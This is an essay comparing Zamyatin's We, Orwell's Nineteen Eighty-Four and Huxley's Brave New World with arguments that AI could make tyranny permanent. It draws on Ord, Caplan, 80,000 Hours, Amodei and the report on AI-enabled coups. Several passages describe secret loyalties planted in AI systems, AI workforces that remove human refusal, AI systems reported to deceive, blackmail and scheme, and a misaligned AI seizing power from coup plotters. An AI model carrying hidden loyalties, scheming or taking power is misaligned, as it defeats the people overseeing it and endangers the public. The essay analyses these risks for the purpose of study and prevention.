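# Zamyatin, Orwell and Huxley in debates about superintelligence and human dignity

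## The three novels and the terms used to compare them with AI

*We*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Brave New World* are dystopian novels about states that control almost everything their subjects do. Yevgeny Zamyatin, a Russian marine engineer, wrote *We* in the first years after the Bolshevik revolution. Aldous Huxley published *Brave New World* in 1932, and George Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1949. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite these novels to describe futures in which humanity survives but no longer directs its own life. Others make similar arguments without naming a novel, leaving readers to draw the comparison.

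The AI in these futures is usually a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The novels by Zamyatin, Orwell and Huxley are relevant to futures in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but something has still gone badly wrong. The fear that a superintelligence might kill everyone can be understood without them.

Agency is the actual capacity to choose goals and affect the world, as distinct from the feeling of being in control. Autonomy is governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. A person can have much more of one than the other. A political prisoner whose convictions are his own has autonomy but very little agency. A powerful official has plenty of agency, but his autonomy is doubtful if somebody else implanted his convictions in childhood. Dignity is the worth that makes it wrong to treat a person as a mere means,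 though some authors also use the word for an excellence that comes in degrees. Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to reverse.

In fiction, "dystopia" means an imagined society markedly worse than the reader's own, while in writing on existential risk it refers more narrowly to a surviving civilization with little or no value.

### Ord's three types of dystopia

The narrower meaning owes much to the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as one that locks humanity into a bad set of futures. This can happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but in a terrible form that nobody can change. Lock-in is essential to this definition, so a murderous regime that falls after eighty years does not qualify.

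Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. *Dystopia*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, gives examples of his types, only one of which comes from the three novels. The forum is a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and the entry was last edited in April 2023.

In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. The EA Forum entry gives *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a fictional example, citing its image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever. Its real-world example is North Korea, arguably a stable dystopia on a local scale. Enforced dystopias tend to be totalitarian, though the definition doesn't require it.

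An undesired dystopia is one that nobody supports. It can exist because what is rational for each person may differ from what is rational for everyone together. If each person does best by consuming without restraint, whatever the others do, then all of them will, and they will exhaust the resource they live on. The blogger Scott Alexander invented a starker example, a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement but obeys, because anyone who stops alone will be killed, and anyone who refuses to join in the killing has broken the second rule.

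In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have but are mistaken about its worth. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, illustrates this in its account of Ord's book with a society that lets illness spread unchecked because its members believe treatment is immoral or unnatural. The EA Forum entry uses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people hand over more and more activity to AI agents or to uploads, which are digital copies of human minds. If digital systems cannot be conscious, or if competition eliminates consciousness because explicit goals take less computation than pleasure and pain, the result is a brilliant, busy civilization in which nobody feels anything. Its inhabitants might still insist that their lives were worth living.

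The EA Forum entry does not mention *Brave New World*, though readers of the three novels would expect it to. Bostrom's society has lost its value because no one is left to experience any, while Huxley's citizens enjoy themselves almost constantly. Whether Huxley's world is a dystopia in the narrow sense therefore depends on what one thinks is valuable, as the entry acknowledges about dystopias in general. A classical utilitarian might consider even a world where everyone lived like today's most privileged people a dystopia, if its permanence ruled out far greater happiness. Someone whose ethics is mainly about preventing suffering might not consider Bostrom's empty civilization a catastrophe.

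### *We*

The narrator of *We* is D-503, a mathematician who is building the *Integral*, a glass rocket meant to carry his government's rule to other planets. He keeps a diary in forty "records" for the beings who live there. According to the official announcement that opens the book, if these beings do not understand that they are receiving "a mathematically faultless happiness", it will be a duty to force them to be happy (Zamiatin 1924, *We*). (This first English translation spells the author's name that way and uses "United State" and "Well-Doer" where others have the One State and the Benefactor.) On one of the city's regulation walks, D-503 meets I-330, a member of the Mephi, an underground group that wants to tear down the Green Wall around the city. *How Yevgeny Zamyatin shaped dystopian fiction* (Gray 2021) recounts how he falls in love with her, which is a crime, and decides to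 report her but finds he cannot. The Benefactor's annual re-election has always been unanimous, but this time a thousand hands go up against him. The Economist's *An eerie dystopian prophecy by a disillusioned Bolshevik* ends its summary with this scene. Revolt breaks out, and D-503 then undergoes an operation that removes his imagination. He informs on I-330 and feels nothing as he watches her being tortured. She gives no one away and is to die the next day. The Wall has been breached, corpses lie about the city, and D-503 is certain that reason will win.

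Control in the One State begins with the Table of Hours, which fixes when everyone wakes, works, eats, walks and goes to bed, so exactly that millions of people lift their spoons to their mouths in the same second. Two hours a day remain free, from 16:00 to 17:00 and from 21:00 to 22:00. D-503 regards them as a flaw and hopes that the state will some day find a place in the Table for all 86,400 seconds of the day.

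In Zamyatin's *We*, the walls are made of glass, and when everyone does the same thing at the same moment, anyone doing something else is easy to spot. The citizens, called Numbers, may lower their curtains only on their sexual days, which a laboratory schedules from the hormones in their blood. They exchange a pink ticket at the house office for a certificate permitting the use of curtains. Any Number may apply for any other as a sexual partner. D-503, the narrator, thinks this has abolished envy, and he notes with approval that transparent walls lighten the work of the Guardians.

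The Guardians are the political police, who watch people and listen through hidden microphones. D-503 feels an instinctive respect for a stooped, S-shaped man before he realizes that the man is probably one of them. The people the Guardians catch go to the Benefactor, who attends the executions in person. His Machine is an improved guillotine that reduces the victim to a puff of smoke and a pool of clear water while official poets recite odes. In *Freedom and Happiness*, his review of the novel, Orwell described the ceremony as plainly a human sacrifice.

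None of this controls what people think, and D-503 rebels anyway. So the authorities announce that they have traced the recent disorders to a disease called imagination, have located the nerve centre responsible, and can cure it with X-rays. Treated patients need no supervision. The state has relied on regulating conduct for a thousand years, and it tries to control the mind only after that fails.

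### *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

Winston Smith lives in London, a provincial city of the superstate Oceania, and works for the Party that governs it. He starts a diary, for which he could be executed, and then a secret affair with Julia, who works in the same ministry. They approach O'Brien, a senior official Winston believes is conspiring against the Party, and get a banned book from him. The book, supposedly by the arch-traitor Emmanuel Goldstein, explains among other things how ruling groups fall. But O'Brien has been loyal to the Party all along. The Thought Police arrest the couple in their rented room, and O'Brien directs Winston's torture in the Ministry of Love. Winston confesses to everything and comes to accept that two and two are five if the Party requires it, but he does not betray Julia until he is taken to Room 101. The Party then releases him. At the end he sits in a café and realizes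 that he loves Big Brother, the leader whose face is on every poster and who may not exist.

The telescreen, the Party's basic instrument, both broadcasts and watches, and Party members can turn it down but not off. They cannot tell when an officer of the Thought Police is looking, so they behave as if one always were, down to the expression on their faces. The system is less complete than its reputation suggests, because it applies to Party members and the "proles" make up about 85 per cent of Oceania's population. Most proles have no telescreen at home, and the Party leaves them to beer, football and cheap songs because it does not think them dangerous.

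Newspeak, a version of English from which Party linguists remove words every year, works more slowly. The theory is that people will eventually be unable to think a heresy if they have no word for it. In the novel, the Party expects Newspeak to replace ordinary English only around 2050, and Winston writes "down with Big Brother" several times in his diary, in ordinary English. Shortform treats the Party's goal as already achieved when it describes the inhabitants as "literally unable to express dissent".

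In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith rewrites records for the Party. When the Party changes an alliance or misses a production target, clerks alter back issues of *The Times* to match the new line and send the originals down chutes to a furnace. A citizen who remembers otherwise has only his own memory as evidence against the printed record, and he learns to doubt that too. The Party calls the skill this requires doublethink, the ability to accept two contradictory beliefs at once.

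The Party sends prisoners who still resist to Room 101, which contains whatever they fear most. Winston fears rats, so O'Brien straps him in front of a cage of them, and Winston screams that they should do it to Julia instead. The Party could have shot him months earlier, but O'Brien explains that it does not make martyrs and changes a heretic's mind before killing him, if it kills him at all.

### *Brave New World*

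Huxley's World State keeps order without the torture of Orwell's Room 101. Bernard Marx, a psychologist who resents being eight centimetres too short for his caste, takes Lenina Crowne on holiday to a reservation in New Mexico where people still bear children and grow old. They meet a woman from the World State who was stranded there years before, and her son John, who was educated on Shakespeare and the local religion. Bernard brings them to London, where John becomes a celebrity known as "the Savage". He adores Lenina but recoils when she offers herself. After his mother dies drugged on soma, he tries to start a riot against the drug, with help from Helmholtz Watson, a slogan writer who wants to write something better. The police bring all three men before Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, who debates happiness with John, exiles the other two and keeps John for further experiment.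 John retreats to a lighthouse and whips himself in penance. Sightseers arrive, the scene turns into an orgy, and he hangs himself.

In the World State, embryos grow in bottles, and technicians raise or stunt them to fit one of five castes, from Alphas, who manage, to Epsilons, who do the crudest work. Farrell (2023) writes in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* that each person gets the degree of intelligence, or stupidity, that will make the job enjoyable. Orwell complained in his 1946 review that Huxley gave no clear reason for such elaborate stratification. The novel does give one, but only late in the story, when Mond tells his prisoners that an earlier government filled Cyprus with Alphas, gave them everything they needed, and faced a civil war within six years.

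Conditioning comes next. Nurses teach lower-caste infants to hate books and flowers by pairing both with alarms and electric shocks. Loudspeakers under sleeping children's pillows repeat slogans thousands of times about the merits of their own caste, the duty to consume and the rule that "everyone belongs to everyone else". Sleep-teaching works for attitudes but not for facts, since the children can recite a sentence about the Nile and still not know which river is longest. Lenina answers most difficulties with one of these slogans, which she takes to be her own opinions.

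Soma removes any discontent that conditioning leaves. The drug produces a few hours of contentment with no hangover, and the state gives workers a daily ration. Citizens have no families, very little solitude and no access to history or serious literature, any of which might cause strong feelings. They spend their free time on casual sex, Electro-magnetic Golf and the "feelies", films that the audience can also touch and smell.

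A few people still turn out too individual, and the state sends them to islands. Mond says that Bernard's punishment is really a reward, because Bernard will live among the most interesting men and women in the world. Helmholtz, given a choice, asks for an island with a bad climate because he thinks storms will help his writing.

Huxley satirized eugenics and central control by an elite in *Brave New World*, but Farrell shows that in essays from the same years he argued both might be necessary to keep civilization from collapse. He distinguished a "humanist" ruler, who would use these powers to raise the quality of the species, from an "economist" ruler, who would use them to supply industry with a large, stable market of people with few and identical tastes. The World State, where people swear by "Our Ford", has the economist kind of ruler. People who cite the novel as a warning against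 any engineering of human beings therefore take a firmer position than Huxley did when he wrote it.

### The three states compared

| | *We* | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | *Brave New World* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules | The Benefactor, with the Guardians as police | The Inner Party, in the name of Big Brother | Ten World Controllers, Mond among them |
| The ruler's stated aim | Happiness, held to be incompatible with freedom | In public, the good of the people; in private, according to O'Brien, power for its own sake | Stability and happiness |
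| Main means of control | Timetable, glass walls, police, execution, finally surgery | Telescreens, Newspeak, falsified records, torture | Bred castes, conditioning, sleep-teaching, soma |
| Do subjects want the system? | Many do; a sizeable resistance does not | The Inner Party does; the rest obey, pretend or pay no attention | Nearly all do |
| How dissent ends | Execution or the operation, with the revolt still going on | Conversion under torture | Exile to an island; the Savage kills himself |

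In Ord's typology, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the clear case of an enforced dystopia. *Brave New World* fits the definition of a desired one, although the state manufactured the desire. *We* falls between the two, because D-503 sincerely loves the Table of Hours while others are ready to die to be rid of it. It is also the only one of the three novels that ends with the regime in visible danger, so its regime may not be locked in at all. None of the novels illustrates the undesired type, in which a system persists though nobody wants it, because each has rulers who understand the system and mean to keep it.

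Gray traces the revolt in all three books to forbidden love. This fits D-503 and Winston but hardly fits the Savage, who runs from Lenina and riots out of grief for his mother.

No machine rules in any of the three novels. Zamyatin's "Machine of the Benefactor" is an instrument of execution operated by a man, and Orwell's telescreen only carries pictures to a human watcher. Zamyatin also describes a "musicometer" that lets anyone produce three sonatas an hour by turning a handle, and Orwell a "versificator" that composes songs for the proles, but these devices only make entertainment. All three states also depend on their subjects' labour. To apply the novels to superintelligence, a writer therefore has to put an AI system in a position that the novelist gave to a person, or treat AI as a new tool for such a person.

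### How the books are related

*We* is usually dated to 1920–21, as it is by Standard Ebooks, but Gray follows the biographer J. A. E. Curtis in dating it to 1919–20. The historian Isaac Deutscher (1955) was wrong to say, in an essay on Orwell's novel, that Zamyatin wrote the book as an émigré in Paris. Zamyatin left Russia only in November 1931, and Gregory Zilboorg's foreword to his 1924 English translation had described him as an author who "still lives in Russia". Soviet publishers refused the novel. A full Russian text was published in New York in 1952, but the book did not appear in the Soviet Union until 1988.

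Huxley wrote *Brave New World* between the spring and August of 1931, according to the Royal Literary Fund essay *Loving Our Slavery*. The American edition of *We* had by then been in print for seven years, and people have long disputed whether he had read it. Orwell said that Huxley's novel "must be partly derived" from Zamyatin's, since both concern a revolt of the primitive human spirit against a rationalized and painless world. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, quoted in Mental Floss, joked that he had ripped off the plot of *Player Piano* from Huxley, who had ripped off Zamyatin. Huxley said that he had not heard of *We* and that his book began as a parody of H. G. Wells's utopian novel *Men Like Gods* (1923).

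Farrell finds some details "eerily close", above all the compulsory exchange of sexual partners, but he traces much of what the books share to Wells, whom both authors knew well. Gray adds another source for Huxley, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1924), which proposed growing embryos outside the womb. The 1924 translation of *We* also weakens one of Orwell's parallels, that both stories take place about six hundred years hence. According to its first page, the state conquered the earth a thousand years before the story starts, though The Economist, like Orwell, puts *We* in the twenty-sixth century. Huxley could have read *We*, but the resemblances do not show that he did, because a common source would explain most of them.

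Orwell's debt to *We* is much better documented. He had heard of the novel years before he could borrow the French translation, and he reviewed it in the weekly *Tribune* on 4 January 1946, which Deutscher points out was before he began writing *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Spectator (1970) reported that he acknowledged the debt, and Parrinder, in *Imagining the Future*, lists *We* among the sources of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Deutscher went further, claiming that Orwell took the main elements of his novel from Zamyatin. Both books have a state employee with a diary, a braver woman, a crime of love, a betrayal, and a hero who ends at peace with his ruler. They also differ considerably, since Julia talks but I-330 never does, and surgery changes D-503 whereas argument and pain change Winston. Mental Floss also compares how the two books use a simple sum. In *We*, two times two is four stands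 for the single truth that everyone must accept, while Winston writes in his diary that all other freedoms follow from the freedom to say that two plus two make four.

In his 1946 review, Orwell also doubted that Zamyatin had aimed *We* chiefly at the Soviet regime, since nobody in the Russia of 1923 would have rebelled because life was getting too safe and comfortable. He took the target to be industrial civilization and called the book "a study of the Machine". He meant mechanized society in general, so the phrase is not evidence that Zamyatin foresaw thinking machines. Gleb Struve, the scholar whose history had introduced Orwell to the book, replied in *Tribune* three weeks later that Zamyatin undoubtedly had the Soviet Union in mind, though he agreed that the novel also protested against the machine age.

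Gray's dating supports Struve's reading, since it means Zamyatin was writing while the Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, grew from about 40,000 people in January 1919 to more than 250,000 in mid-1921. The Cheka had also arrested him twice in 1919. But there seems little reason to choose between the two targets, since Zilboorg, who corresponded with Zamyatin, already saw both in 1924, when he wrote that the problem of the creative individual was as acute under Bolshevik dictatorship "as it is in Ford's factory".

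Orwell preferred *We* to *Brave New World* because Zamyatin had grasped the irrational side of totalitarianism, its cruelty for its own sake and its worship of a leader. He found no hunger for power in Huxley's rulers and no strong motive for them to stay at the top, so he did not believe such a society could endure.

Three years later, on 21 October 1949, Huxley wrote to thank Orwell for a copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He had briefly taught French at Eton in 1917, where Orwell, then Eric Blair, was one of his pupils. After some praise, Huxley said he doubted that "the policy of the boot-on-the-face can go on indefinitely", because rulers would find less wasteful methods. He thought they would discover within a generation that conditioning infants and hypnotizing adults under barbiturates governed better than clubs and prisons, and that "suggesting people into loving their servitude" satisfied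 the lust for power just as well as flogging them. His forecast of the method was wrong, since no government came to rule by drugged hypnosis. It is also an odd description of his own novel, in which Mond gave up a scientific career he loved to look after other people's happiness. Huxley now ascribed to such rulers the lust for power that Orwell had found lacking in them.

In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), a book of essays, Huxley repeated the comparison with more confidence. He wrote that his prophecies were coming true much sooner than he had expected, and that the odds now favoured his kind of dictatorship over Orwell's because rewards control behaviour more effectively than punishments in the long run. Huxley had concluded that Orwell's imaginary state would not last because its methods were too wasteful, and Orwell had concluded the same of Huxley's because its rulers wanted too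 little.

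## Orwell and the argument that AI could make tyranny permanent

Orwell and Huxley each doubted that the other's imaginary state would last, and the banned book that O'Brien gives Winston contains a theory of what brings such states down. Its supposed author, Emmanuel Goldstein, argues that a ruling group can fall in only four ways: an outside power conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the confidence and the will to rule. These causes usually work together. Goldstein concludes that a ruling class that could guard against all four "would remain in power permanently". O'Brien later claims to have helped write the book, but he tells Winston that its description of the world is true.

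Goldstein believes the Party has already dealt with conquest and revolt. The three superstates cannot conquer one another, and the masses do not revolt just because they are oppressed, since people with nothing to compare their lives to never notice that they are oppressed. The two remaining dangers are close to the top, where a new group of "able, under-employed, power-hungry people" could form or liberal doubts could spread among the rulers. He calls the problem educational, meaning that the Party must continually shape the minds of its own members.

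Some writers now argue that AI could protect a regime far better than education does. The result would be stable totalitarianism, total political control that lasts for centuries or longer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign competition, internal resistance, and the trouble that follows when a leader dies or steps down. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could weaken each of them. The list overlaps heavily with Goldstein's, but the profile does not mention Orwell. An earlier version named him only in a note quoting Ord.

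In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He considers what a government that owned it could do. Swarms of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so. A personal AI agent with years of information about its user could shape all of that user's opinions. An AI strategist, or "virtual Bismarck", could plan strategy, including how best to use the drones, surveillance and propaganda. Amodei names *Nineteen Eighty-Four* when he warns that the world could split into autocratic blocs. Neither he nor 80,000 Hours works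 from Goldstein's list, so comparing AI with each cause on it is an interpretation of their arguments.

### Conquest and revolt

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Nuclear weapons have since made conquest much harder. In early 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan went through Goldstein's book passage by passage on the blog Econlib. He points out that nobody invades a nuclear power, which is why the Kims can ignore world opinion however backward North Korea becomes. AI adds little to the safety of a regime in that position and could reduce it. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. If so, a nuclear-armed dictatorship with worse AI than its neighbours would be easier to conquer than it is now.

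80,000 Hours argues that a dictatorship with the best AI might conquer its rivals or threaten them into submission, leaving no outside power to remove it. Amodei compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. He also thinks a lead could keep growing, since each generation of AI can help design the next.

Caplan agrees with Goldstein about revolt. In another of the Econlib posts, he observes that millions of Soviet citizens starved in the 1930s without putting the regime in any danger of internal revolt, while the collapse came in the 1980s, when conditions were excellent by Soviet standards. Would-be rebels also have to act together, a coordination problem he calls crushing. Caplan (2007) makes the academic version of this case in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, arguing against Ludwig von Mises, who held that dictators must follow public opinion or lose power.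 If Caplan is right, AI surveillance and propaganda would mostly strengthen protection against revolt that regimes already had. The telescreen, the most quoted device in Orwell's novel, would then matter less to how long a regime lasts than its fame suggests.

Caplan also finds the Thought Police implausibly efficient. Winston's neighbour Parsons, whose children denounce him, is the only clear case of a loyal person arrested by mistake, whereas real totalitarian regimes persecuted loyal followers in large numbers (Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary*). AI might bring a real government closer to the Thought Police's efficiency, or it might multiply the mistakes. A system that wrongly flagged one per cent of 100 million loyal citizens would produce a million false suspects. Past regimes survived many such errors, so accuracy probably matters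 more to the victims than to the ruler.

Goldstein ties revolt to bad government, which AI could do more to help a dictator avoid. Even the most personal of dictators has to know what his subjects need to stay in power, but Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that dictators almost always end up in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal and incompetent subordinates. Software that analysed communications and economic data directly could supply the information that frightened officials leave out. It would need true data, though, and an AI system trained on the archives that Winston's ministry falsifies would reproduce the Party's lies.

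New technology also helps citizens, who can use phones and encrypted messages to organise. Amodei accepts that countermeasures may exist, but argues that they will work only for people with comparably powerful AI. Most populations would lack such AI even if their government had it.

### The people a ruler depends on

AI could have its greatest effect on Goldstein's third cause, the discontented middle. Oceania needs the clerks and technicians of its Outer Party, whom Goldstein compares to the hands of the state, so the Party has to watch and indoctrinate them constantly. A government that could replace them with machines would have much less reason to care what they thought.

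*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this point for real governments, and its summary does so without referring to Orwell. Even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power, because armies need soldiers and policies need civil servants to carry them out (summary posted on the EA Forum). Those people can refuse, and military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust. Amodei similarly writes that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be.

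Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI that surpasses the best human experts would remove this check. An institution's leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, so that no one carrying out their orders would be inclined to refuse. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties during development. A general's drones might then work perfectly until they started obeying the person who tampered with them. Finally, a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, persuasion and planning until they were strong enough to act.

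Forethought, the research group that published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson says plotters might subvert the existing armed forces, build an AI-controlled force of their own, or win an election and then use AI to dismantle the checks on their office.

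An AI-enabled coup differs from revolution as Goldstein understands it. In his account, the middle overthrows the high by promising the low liberty and justice to enlist them, then pushes them back into servitude. Plotters who use AI need not promise the low anything, so a bargain that has sometimes forced new rulers to make concessions, at least at first, would disappear.

A ruler who did all this would still have two weaknesses. The first is that replacing officers and officials with AI produces the able, under-employed people Goldstein warns about, and they will foresee their replacement while the state still needs them. The ruler may therefore be in most danger when the replacement is half finished. The second is rivalry at the top. Caplan complains that Orwell neglected the possibility of a power struggle within the Inner Party, which he thinks would by itself make Oceania unstable enough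 for regime change. AI would not end such struggles and might intensify them, since whoever gained control of the systems would need no other allies.

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies meant to keep control of AI divided. They want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. In Goldstein's terms (a comparison they do not make), these measures would preserve a middle group with enough power to say no.

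### Succession and the loss of will

Goldstein writes that the determining factor is ultimately "the mental attitude of the ruling class itself". Caplan (2008) reached a similar view of real dictatorships in *The totalitarian threat*. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. In the abstract, he estimates that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and adds that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to retain power.

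None of the main totalitarian regimes lasted long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent or accidental. War destroyed Hitler's Reich after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union and China suffered no such defeat but softened after Stalin and Mao died, when their successors reduced the killing and, in China, let people return to relatively normal lives.

Caplan links succession to foreign rivals. A totalitarian state that isolates itself falls behind freer and richer countries, while one that tries to keep up has to let its future leaders learn how those countries live, and they lose faith in the system before they inherit it. He calls this the "totalitarian dilemma" in the extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), and concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession. Longer lives for dictators would help directly. Behavioural engineering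 might make successors more reliable, as might genetic screening for personality, which a government could use to select for obedience, much as Huxley's hatcheries do. Better surveillance would also help, but it matters less in Caplan's theory because Stalin's successors already had plenty of police.

In later posts, Caplan added a reason for successors to soften even without foreign influence. He argued that revolutions favour "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", but an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who outnumber the believers after about two generations. He thinks Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms without realising how dangerous they were and was then too squeamish to save his power by mass murder. Caplan believes that the Soviet Union would still exist if a self-confident Stalinist had been in his place. One of Caplan's readers, John Alcorn, doubted that so much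 depended on one man. Soviet citizens were increasingly exposed to Western life in the 1970s and 1980s through travel, media and contraband, and Alcorn thought this had probably eroded the rulers' confidence whoever was in charge.

Oceania's answer to the succession problem is Big Brother, whom nobody has ever seen and who, Goldstein says, will probably never die. The real rulers are replaceable, and they choose their successors by examination rather than by birth. Goldstein compares this to the Catholic Church, which has outlived every hereditary aristocracy by recruiting its members. But the Church has changed a great deal in that time, and the aims of a tyranny that survived for centuries might also change enough to make it tolerable.

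*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stop a regime's goals from drifting. Its abstract, which does not mention Orwell, claims that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. 80,000 Hours applies the idea to a dictator, who could put an AI system in charge of the army, the police and the computer networks, with instructions to continue after his death. Many copies of the system, error-correcting software and regular moves to new hardware would keep its goals the same. Like Big Brother, the dictator would need no successor. The careerists who succeed true believers in Caplan's account would not gain power, because the AI would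 still be pursuing the dictator's goals.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AI could make a tyranny permanent, but a ruler would still have to choose to use it that way. As long as he can change the AI's instructions, he or his heirs can lose their nerve, as Gorbachev did. If he gives up that ability, he no longer fully rules. O'Brien wants power for its own sake, so he would have good reason to refuse a machine that left his successors with none. A dictator who cared more about his ideology or his place in history might accept. The person most likely to make a tyranny permanent is therefore closer to one of Caplan's true believers than to O'Brien.

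### How likely a thousand-year tyranny is

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. When he quoted the figure on Econlib in 2008, he said that of all the catastrophes in the book containing his chapter, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over this one.

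A short calculation shows how much a thousand years demands. If a regime has the same probability *p* of collapsing in every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Soviet system lasted 74 years, counting from the revolution of 1917 to 1991, so a yearly risk of 1 in 74 is a natural starting point. (80,000 Hours gives 79 years, which would make little difference.)

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
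|---|---|---|
| 1 in 74 (1.35%) | 26% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 148 (0.68%) | 51% | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

To have an even chance of lasting a millennium, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse about one-twentieth of the Soviet Union's. Suppose that half of the Soviet risk came from succession and that AI removed that half. The chance of lasting a thousand years would rise about 900-fold, but only to about 0.1 per cent. Goldstein was right, then, that a ruling class would have to guard against all four causes of its fall, because removing one or two would prolong a tyranny without making it close to permanent.

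Treating the risk as constant is a simplification, because the danger to a regime is concentrated around wars and the deaths of leaders and, on Caplan's account, grows once the founders are gone. The 74-year figure also depends on what counts as collapse, since Caplan describes the worst of Soviet totalitarianism as ending with Stalin. One regime's lifespan is weak evidence of the next regime's risk.

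Uncertainty about a tyranny's yearly risk of collapse matters more than any of this. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a future tyranny would be as fragile as the Soviet Union, and a 5 per cent chance that AI would cut its yearly risk of collapse to 0.01 per cent. Its overall chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 4.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. The fact that past dictatorships were short-lived is therefore weaker evidence against a permanent one than the first row of the table suggests. The main question is whether AI could push the risk that low, and history offers no direct evidence because no past regime had such AI.

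Caplan's estimate of the risk, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, depends heavily on his assumptions. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would raise it from 5 per cent to 10 if governments regulated the technology extensively, but lower it to 3 if people had reproductive freedom. The estimate would fall to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rise to 25 per cent if only one country were left. Caplan therefore attributes almost all of the danger to political unification, which is why he opposes world government even as a protection against other catastrophes.

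80,000 Hours made its own rough estimate of about 0.3 per cent for the next century or so. It multiplied a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible by a 25 per cent chance that someone tries it and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The 25 per cent chance of an attempt looks low. 80,000 Hours reports that the research institute V-Dem classifies about half of the world's countries as autocracies, and it would be surprising if none of their leaders tried in a hundred years. If an attempt were certain, the total would be about 1.25 per cent. The 5 per cent chance of success is harder to judge, and 80,000 Hours set it low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

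### Whether the ruler could control the AI

All of this assumes intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its users or operators intend. Amodei, whose company trains such systems, writes that there is ample evidence that they are unpredictable and difficult to control, and he lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours researchers have seen. A dictator would have the same difficulty controlling them, and fewer people would be willing to tell him that something had gone wrong. Error correction would not solve this problem, because it preserves whatever goals the system has, including any that its builders got wrong.

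A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make the problem worse, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use humans to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, the plotters would have made it very easy for it to take power for itself.

This is a serious objection for the ruler, but it is less comforting to his subjects, who would exchange a human tyrant for an AI system that nobody controls. It also does not make an attempt much less likely, because a man who already risks execution by staging a coup may well accept the risk of losing control of the AI system. Stable totalitarianism becomes more feasible if alignment turns out to be easy, while hard alignment would make attempts at it more dangerous for everyone.

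### The nuclear truce and rival states

Goldstein's confidence that no one can conquer Oceania rests on an invented history in which the great powers fought a nuclear war in the 1950s, saw that a few more bombs would end organised society, and stopped without making an agreement. Caplan calls this probably the least plausible feature of the scenario. Leaders reckless enough to start such a war would all have to become prudent during it, at about the same time. Colleagues of the first leader to suggest a ceasefire would see him as a traitor, and the enemy would think him weak.

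If he is right, a world of three totalitarian superpowers would be more likely to end in ruins than to last for ever. But his objection concerns stopping a nuclear war halfway, and deterrence requires only that nobody start one. Alcorn, commenting on the same post, thought fear of retaliation a far more believable reason for the superstates to leave one another alone than Goldstein's, that conquest would force them to absorb foreign populations. Deterrence could therefore keep the blocs stable without Orwell's truce. They would still have to avoid a major war for a very long time, and even a yearly risk of 0.07 per cent adds up to about a 50 per cent chance of war over a thousand years.

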